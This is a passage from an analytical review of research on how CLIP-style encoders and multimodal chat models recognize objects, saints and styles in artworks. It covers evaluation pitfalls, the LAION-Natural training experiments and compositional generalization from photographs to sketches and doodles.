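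Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both copies the same answer in 12 of the 36 pairs, or 33%, in all three tests. GPT-4o did so in 25% to 28%. CLIP ViT-L/14 did so in 56% of pairs with names alone and 86% with descriptions. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a program that always answered "Mary" would be consistent on every pair. But Gemini's inconsistency is surprising, given that it was right on 90% of ArtDL.

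If the model was also right on 90% of the ArtDL copies in these pairs, it got about 32 of them right. Since only 12 of its answers matched, it could then have been right on at most 16 of the Wikidata copies, or 44%. This is close to its score on the whole Wikidata collection, so the drop probably has little to do with which paintings the collection contains.

Spinaci and colleagues suggest image size as one cause. They downloaded the Wikidata images at their original sizes, which vary widely. CLIP shrinks every picture to the same small size, so two copies of a picture become almost identical before classification. This can explain why CLIP was consistent, but not why Gemini should make such serious errors on a larger copy. In one published example, Gemini identified Jerome in the ArtDL copy and Catherine in the Wikidata copy. A change of size might blur a small attribute, but it should rarely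 cause a model to confuse an old man with a young woman.

They also suggest that the chat models may have been trained on ArtDL and the Iconclass set, including the labels, but less on the Wikidata set. This could have raised the scores on the first two. It doesn't explain the pairs well, because a model that had memorized who appears in a painting should usually recognize another copy of it, unless the memory was tied to one particular file.

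A fault in the evaluation pipeline, such as attaching answers to the wrong paintings, fits the evidence better. Suppose a model names 85% of the saints correctly, but the program attaches 60% of the answers to the wrong paintings. If a misplaced answer is right by chance 20% of the time, the measured accuracy is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 20% = 46%. GPT-4o received five images per request, so its answers could have been swapped. CLIP and SigLIP ran through separate software.

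Three details support this explanation:

- GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 45% and 46% on Wikidata with names alone, although they ranged from 75% to 83% on the Iconclass set. A shared fault could produce such similar scores.
- The number of test images varied. All the CLIP and SigLIP percentages for Wikidata correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 703, and all the chat models' percentages to whole numbers out of 682. Gemini's 45.89%, for instance, is 313 out of 682. Neither total matches the 718 paintings in the study's description.
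- The mistakes in the published examples, such as Catherine for Jerome, look more like another painting's answer than a misreading of the picture.

The missing images do not prove that answers were matched to the wrong images. The same general procedure worked well on ArtDL, so such a fault would have to depend on something particular to the Wikidata files. Very large images could have caused it if some failed to load and the program then matched the remaining answers to the wrong files. Sending the 36 pairs again, one image per request, at the original size and then at a common size, would test this. Until someone runs that test, the Wikidata results are poor evidence that SigLIP recognizes saints better than chat models.

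### CLIP's features follow content more than style

In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP models match 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington with short written summaries. The best model ranked the correct summary first for 83% of the works and among the top five for 97%. Random choice would rank the correct summary first less than 0.1% of the time.

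The summaries mentioned style and period as well as the depicted objects, and the published example names Vincent van Gogh. A model could use the artist's name to rule out most of the collection. Summaries limited to visible people and things would test recognition better.

CLIP was much less accurate at naming styles. Its best model chose the correct style for 46% of the works and often confused related styles such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism. Asperti and colleagues also found that pairs of works with very similar features often shared a subject but not a style. They attribute this to the training texts, which usually describe what a picture shows.

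They treat this as a limitation, but for the cross-depiction problem it is an advantage. A program that looks for horses should give a Baroque horse and an Impressionist horse similar features. In raw pixels, by contrast, Cai and colleagues found that style usually separated images more than the object did. The evidence from CLIP is weaker because it rests on a few selected pairs and on how well the word for a style matches a picture.

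CLIP can also fail to detect missing objects when features are similar. An image generator was given a prompt for two knights fighting on horseback but produced only one. Human raters marked the picture down, but CLIP still gave it a high similarity to the prompt. CLIP's similarity score also didn't reflect a missing person in a picture meant to show one person offering another a flower. OpenAI had already found that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects.

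Asperti and colleagues also tried to predict human ratings of visible defects, such as extra fingers or distorted bodies, from CLIP's features, but a linear formula explained almost none of the variation in the ratings. CLIP's image encoder may still contain information about anatomy, because a linear formula can miss complex patterns and the researchers used only the final output. Bolya and colleagues found that the best features for detection in their CLIP-like model were in its middle layers, so those layers might be a better place to start looking for signs of misplaced limbs in art.

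### Ships and forests as evidence of style

Chat models also rely on what an artwork depicts when they name its style. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026), Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues cut artworks into 16 patches each, passed the patches through the open chat model Qwen3 and recorded its internal activity. They broke this activity down into 128 recurring patterns, which they call concepts, and showed six art historians the patches that activated each one most strongly. The historians judged 93 of the concepts (73%) to be at least moderately coherent. Some corresponded to a kind of object and others to a colour or texture, but most combined the two.

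To test whether the concepts affected the answers, the researchers blurred the four patches of a painting most closely linked to its style. This lowered the probability of the correct style more than blurring random patches did. In one Romantic painting, the important patches showed a ship, blue water and birds.

The art historians thought the model relied too much on such content. For example, it associated trees and forests with Romanticism more strongly than they did. When the model labels a style correctly, it may therefore be relying more on recognizing a forest than on recognizing how the forest is painted.

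The same study found that GPT-5 and Qwen3 correctly identified 75% and 74% of cubist works when choosing among five modern styles. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, identified 4%. Angular shapes and muted colours may be enough to identify the style, so these scores do not measure whether a model can find the woman in a cubist portrait.

### Objects that chat models missed or invented

A model's descriptions of artworks are better evidence of what it recognizes than its style labels are. Padó and Thomas asked three open chat models eight questions about each of 38 artworks, including what the work shows and which emotions and symbols it contains. The researchers, a computational linguist and an art historian, judged the answers themselves.

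The models described most recognizable subjects well, across periods and techniques. They did worse on allegories and on nearly abstract works by Turner, Whistler and Rothko. In Albrecht Dürer's engraving of Melancholy, one model added a halo to the winged woman, and another described an angel holding a baby. Halos and angels holding babies are common in religious art, which suggests that the models added what usually accompanies wings.

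Expectations can also make a model miss objects. Eugène Delacroix painted Medea holding a dagger as she prepares to kill her children. The largest model described a tender moment between a woman and a child, and Padó and Thomas list the dagger among the symbols the models overlooked. A detector trained on boxes around daggers would not have this problem, since its output doesn't have to fit a consistent story about the whole scene.

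The form of the question also affects the answer. When asked whether a work contained a symbol, the models almost always said yes, and they counted colours or facial expressions as symbols. A museum that asks a model "Is there a dog in this painting?" about every picture should therefore check its answers on paintings known to have no dog.

Knowledge of famous paintings can also lead a model to describe objects that are not in the picture. The largest model mistook Georges Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his better-known *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* and mixed the two in its description. *CANVAS* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and seven of about 150 descriptions identified the specific work. The models may have recognized others without naming them. Testing on obscure works would reduce this problem.

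### Medieval illuminations

Most pictures in manuscript collections are obscure. In *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations*, Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène (2026) used 9,735 manuscript pages that experts had labelled with 2,333 concepts, from animals and buildings to biblical scenes. Nearly half of the concepts appear on fewer than ten pages.

The researchers compared a small chat model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with classifiers built on the image encoder DINOv3. They trained both on the labelled pages. The best classifier's first suggestion was correct for 69.6% of the pages. This classifier combines features from separate patches of a page instead of using one summary of the whole, which should help when a page contains several scenes.

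Classifiers did best on visible things such as animals and objects. The chat model was less precise, but its suggestions were useful for scenes that require interpretation, such as biblical episodes. Jolivet and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. The chat model they tested has only 4 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show how a much larger one would perform.

One failed experiment shows how much the chat model depended on language. When the researchers replaced the names of the concepts with arbitrary codes, the model learned to produce codes in the correct format but never learned which code belonged to which picture. With ordinary names, it could build on what it had already learned about the words.

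### Newer chat models

The chat models in the saints study are now several generations old. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests known weaknesses in visual tasks, and in it Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 to 31 points on three measures. Google has since released Gemini 4.

Recent tests on museum images have often used smaller models. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for the title, culture, period, origin and maker of 750 museum objects. The models got all five right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. Most of these questions are about an object's history rather than what it depicts, so a model could correctly identify a painted horse and still fail the test.

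*AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for the stronger models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, matching shapes and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On puzzles that differed from the standard set, the scores were 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%. As with the visual anagrams, success on jigsaws would not show that a model can recognize cubist figures. A direct test of how well these models recognize art would use the saints, with one image per request, and the figures in Picasso's paintings.

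## LAION-Natural: does CLIP abstract, or has it seen art before?

CLIP loses much less accuracy on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet do. This may be because it learned abstract features that identify a horse in any kind of picture, or because its training images included a lot of art, including sketches of horses.

Retraining CLIP on the same number of images, but with no art among them, would help decide between these explanations. If CLIP learns the abstraction from photographs, its accuracy on art should hardly change. If it depends on having seen art, its accuracy should fall to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet, which contains very little art.

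CLIP might also learn what horses look like from photographs, and learn how sketching changes an object's appearance from sketches of other things. It would then recognize sketched horses almost as well if only the horse sketches were removed from its training data, but much less well if all sketches were removed.

OpenAI has kept CLIP's training images private, so researchers train their own versions. Most of the experiments below use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images paired with text.

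### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its training images

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's good results on unusual images. They measured *effective robustness*, which for art is

effective robustness = accuracy on art − β(accuracy on photographs)

where β is a curve fitted to the scores of networks trained on ImageNet. It gives the accuracy on art that one would expect from an ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs. The correction matters because networks that do better on photographs usually do better on art too. For a network that scores 68% on ImageNet photographs, the curve predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. If a model scores 68% on photographs and 45% on sketches, its effective robustness is about 31 points.

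Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the text used in training, the wording of the prompts and the contrastive training method. Earlier work had already ruled out the first by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

To test the effect of text, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these photographs with their text was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Contrastive training on ImageNet without text also produced little or no effective robustness.

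More than a hundred experiments with prompts gave a similar result. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing random guesses into the model's predictions has the same effect, because guessing works equally badly on photographs and art.

Changing the images did help. The researchers trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without their text, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It averaged 18.8% accuracy on unusual test sets, close to the 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same images with all their text. Both had higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet.

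Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. But a diverse collection may contain more varied photographs, more art or both, and their experiments don't show which of these matters for recognizing art.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it.

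To find out how much these close matches helped, the researchers deleted them and retrained CLIP. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without repeated images, and added ImageNet's photographs. For each test image, they used CLIP's features to find the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that one. If the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, they would delete a LAION sketch of a dog with a similarity of 0.8 but keep a sketch of a teapot with a similarity of 0.4.

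This removed 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. For ImageNet-R, the researchers removed 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Close matches to the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success. But the training set still contained sketches of other things, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment didn't test whether CLIP could succeed without training on art. They had considered removing all sketches but couldn't decide what counted as one. They were unsure, for example, about tattoos and photographs of objects with a small sketch on them.

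### Separating photographs from renditions

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, used texture to distinguish natural images from renditions. Pictures that keep fine texture count as natural, even if they are high-quality computer renderings. Most sketches, paintings and graphics count as renditions because their texture is flat or simplified. The researchers labelled mixed cases, such as collages and tattoos on a clearly visible arm, as ambiguous.

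One researcher labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%. The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train two classifiers, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98% of the images each one selected from a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifiers missed many suitable images. On a separate test set, the classifier for natural images found only 44% of the natural images.

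Even with this strict setting, 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, counted as renditions. With a looser setting, the share was 13.9%. For ImageNet's training set, the shares were 0.4% and 1.2%.

The 2023 study had removed close matches to six test sets at once from one training set. The researchers found that this training set still contained about 12 million clear renditions, or three quarters of those in LAION-200M.

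The researchers used the images that passed the strict setting to build LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, including those from DomainNet. DomainNet has about 596,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six domains: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles ("quickdraw"). In samples labelled by hand, 10% of DomainNet's paintings counted as natural images and 11% of its photographs counted as renditions.

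### CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from scratch on several sets of about 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural, no renditions | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
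| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained without renditions was 17.81% accurate on renditions, compared with 42.07% for the model trained with 16 million of them. Replacing 28% of the photographs with renditions therefore multiplied accuracy on renditions by 2.4 and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. Since the two models differed so little on natural images, the weakness of the model trained without renditions was specific to art.

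The model trained without renditions scored higher on the uncleaned test sets, at 21.98%, but that score overstated its ability to recognize art because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

At each training-set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images was about as accurate on natural test sets as one trained on a random sample of LAION-200M. On most rendition test sets, it was only about 40% as accurate as the other model.

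The effective robustness results help explain what Fang and colleagues found. On difficult photographs, such as objects in unusual positions, a model trained on LAION-Natural was as robust as one trained on LAION-200M. On renditions, its robustness was much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet. Training on more varied photographs makes a model more robust to other photographs, but recognizing art depends much more on having art in the training set.

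The model trained without renditions still did far better than random guessing, which would be right at most 0.5% of the time, so some of what it learned from photographs evidently carried over to art. Its 17.81% accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the classifier probably let some renditions through. If only 1% of LAION-Natural were renditions, the model would have trained on 570,000 of them.

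### More photographs reduce the need for art

Another experiment provides better evidence of abstraction. The researchers started with training sets containing different numbers of natural images and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on art, so some of what a model learns from photographs also applies to art. A model that already knows many objects and their names from photographs may mainly need to learn how artists simplify them.

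However, adding a small number of renditions improved accuracy on art more than adding a much larger number of photographs did. The renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, but this benefit soon levelled off.

The study gives two conflicting ranges for the best mixture for doing well on both. In the text, the recommended ratio of renditions to natural images is between 1:3 and 1:1, but in the caption of the corresponding figure it is between 1:1 and 3:1. A training set of 4 million images could therefore need anywhere from 1 million to 3 million renditions, so it is worth checking the plotted results before planning one.

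### Sketches of objects that CLIP had seen only in other styles

LAION-Natural is designed to contain no art, so it can't be used to test whether a model can combine familiar objects with familiar styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with smaller training sets whose contents they could control, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

They combined the captioned ImageNet photographs of Fang and colleagues with images from DomainNet. For each kind of art, they tested CLIP on 15 objects, including a banana, a lion and a saxophone, and it had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The training sets for each test were of similar size. These are average accuracies over three training runs:

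| Training images | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Doodle | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other kinds of art | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| The same, plus the tested kind of art showing other objects | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| The same, plus the tested kind of art showing the tested objects | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

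Training on other kinds of art helped CLIP recognize sketches even when it had seen no sketches in training. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 30.1%, which is 43% of the way to the 44.3% it reached after training on sketches of the tested objects. Clipart and paintings contributed most of this gain, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy.

On paintings, by contrast, CLIP reached 82% of its highest score when trained on photographs alone, and the other kinds of art didn't help. This may be because DomainNet's paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs. How much CLIP depends on seeing art therefore varies greatly with the kind of art, which an average over all renditions hides.

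CLIP was slightly less accurate at recognizing objects like a sketched banana when it had trained on sketches of other objects (28.1%) than when it had trained on no sketches (30.1%), although one would expect those sketches to help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of 330 objects, all of which were also possible answers in the test. CLIP might therefore have become more likely to choose those answers for anything that looked like a sketch.

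To check this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closes 70% of the gap between photographs alone and the highest score. In another experiment, accuracy improved steadily as they removed more of the competing objects from the training sketches. CLIP can thus combine an object it learned from other pictures with a style it learned from other objects, though not perfectly.

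This may explain why removing near-copies had so little effect in 2023. Deleting sketches very similar to the test images left millions of other renditions, from which CLIP could still learn how artists simplify objects. Kempf and colleagues propose this interpretation but say it needs further analysis.

Two later studies support the importance of variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used images of simple shapes and coloured digits. Models recognized new combinations better when they had trained on more different values of a property, even if each value appeared in no more combinations than before. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) similarly found that the number of different combinations mattered more than the number of images when training models to generate images. If this also holds for recognizing art, a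 training set should show many objects in many styles rather than more pictures of the same few combinations.

### Why CLIP failed on doodles

CLIP classified at most 4.8% of the doodles correctly unless its training data included doodles of the tested objects, in which case it classified more than half correctly. The doodles therefore contained enough information to identify the objects, but CLIP could not identify them from training on photographs and other art alone.

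The captions may have encouraged CLIP to keep doodles separate, because half of them named the kind of picture, as in "a doodle of a lion". Kempf and colleagues retrained CLIP with captions that only called each image an image or a picture. Its final features for doodles became more similar to those for other images, but accuracy on new objects was still only 0.7%.

The researchers then examined the layers that produce those final features. For each object in each style, they identified the neurons with the largest effect on CLIP's answer and the earlier neurons that most influenced them. They call each group of connected neurons a *circuit*. The circuits for doodles overlapped less with the circuits for the same objects in other styles. Average similarity on one measure was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

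Suppose CLIP uses mostly the same neurons to recognize photographed and painted lions, but a separate group to recognize doodles. Training on doodles of cats and houses would improve that group without connecting it to what CLIP has learned about lions from photographs, so CLIP still wouldn't recognize a doodle of a lion.

The results for clipart and sketches fit this explanation. When the researchers added other kinds of art to the training set, the share of most important final features in common with other kinds of picture rose by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

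All this evidence is correlational. Doodles look so different from photographs that their appearance alone may cause both the different circuits and the errors. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to make a network use the same circuits for doodles and photographs and see whether its accuracy improved.

### Do the results hold for larger models and other definitions of art?

The LAION-Natural experiments used a small version of CLIP and at most 57 million images, while today's large models train on billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the results to hold at larger scales because the loss on renditions barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images. This is reasonable evidence, but it requires extrapolating to training sets dozens of times larger.

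Kempf and colleagues used even less data, with base collections of about 0.5 million to 10 million images. When they started from a larger collection, CC12M, adding other kinds of art helped less, raising accuracy on sketches only from 48.3% to 51.2%. But the supposedly photographic starting set already contained many sketches and clipart images, which probably explains why accuracy was so high before other art was added.

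The definition of a rendition is also open to criticism because it depends on texture, so a very detailed oil painting could count as natural and stay in LAION-Natural. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing pictures with simplified texture, which is not quite the same as removing art. A different definition might produce a smaller or larger loss.

The LAION experiments also didn't control which objects appeared. Some of the tested objects may be more common in LAION's renditions than in its photographs, so a model trained without renditions may have had less chance to learn them. The nearly equal scores on natural images suggest this wasn't a large problem. Kempf and colleagues controlled the objects much more carefully and also found large gaps, so differences in objects probably don't explain the main result.

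Later work on domain generalization has largely accepted that web-trained models need new tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for harder tests made of images that CLIP is unlikely to have encountered. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides existing benchmarks, including PACS, by scoring how well a pretrained model already matches each image with its label. A low score is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, though, because most of the labels at the very lowest scores are wrong.

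### Models trained on images without text

Self-supervised models such as DINOv2 learn from images alone, so they offer a way to study the training pictures separately from their captions. *Franca* (2025), which introduces another model of this kind, compares several of them with models trained on text. For each, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's features using ImageNet's training images, then tested it on renditions:

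| Model | Training images | Text used? | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | no | 84.0% | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | LVD-142M, 142 million | no | 86.3% | 74.4% | 59.3% |
| Web-SSL ViT-G | 2 billion from the web | no | 84.7% | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 2 billion from the web | yes | 86.2% | 87.8% | 66.4% |

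Training DINOv2 on the larger and more diverse LVD-142M instead of ImageNet-21K raised accuracy by about 2 points on photographs but by 13 to 14 points on renditions. This agrees with the results for CLIP. However, part of the gain came from the LVD-142M version also learning from a larger DINOv2 model.

The 45.4% on sketches is a good score for a model trained without text on 13 million images from ImageNet-21K. The score would be strong evidence of abstraction if those images were all photographs, but the researchers did not screen them for art. If the training set has the same share of renditions as the smaller ImageNet, it contains between 50,000 and 160,000 renditions.

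DINO, an older model, was trained only on ImageNet, a smaller dataset that is almost entirely photographic. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used DINO's features to compress a collection of artworks in ten styles into one artificial image per style, and these images still represented the styles well. Features learned almost only from photographs can therefore describe differences between artistic styles. The experiment did not test whether these features can identify the same object in a painting and a photograph.

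Text may also matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded. In the table, OpenCLIP beats Web-SSL by 12 points on ImageNet-R but by only 1.5 points on photographs, though the two models were trained on different collections. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP was consistently better on unfamiliar kinds of art than classifiers trained with labels alone, which they attribute to the richer information in captions.

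### Are people a fair standard?

The main reason to expect a model to recognize objects in unfamiliar styles is that people seem to do so easily. But nearly everyone, including the people who marked the figures in Picasso's paintings, grew up seeing drawn pictures, so a model trained only on photographs has a disadvantage that few people have had.

People appear to need far fewer examples, since looking at 16 million renditions for ten seconds each would take more than seven years at 16 hours a day. They also have experience that no collection of photographs provides, such as handling and drawing objects.

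Using images that are new to both people and models makes the comparison fairer. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways that they expected to be very rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from many small unrelated pictures. Nineteen people and a range of models sorted the results into 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best people, so current models can cope with some kinds of unfamiliar image. However, the distorted images often keep visible parts of the original photograph, whereas a line drawing leaves out nearly everything a photograph would show.

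Kempf and colleagues' tests on objects missing from the training sketches or doodles are closer to the situation people face. Someone who knows what doodles look like and sees a saxophone for the first time can probably recognize a doodle of one later. On sketches of missing objects, CLIP scored 36.9%, fairly close to its best score of 44.3%. On doodles it scored 1.7%, compared with a best score of 51.5%. Lack of exposure to doodles can't explain that failure, because CLIP had trained on thousands of doodles of other objects.
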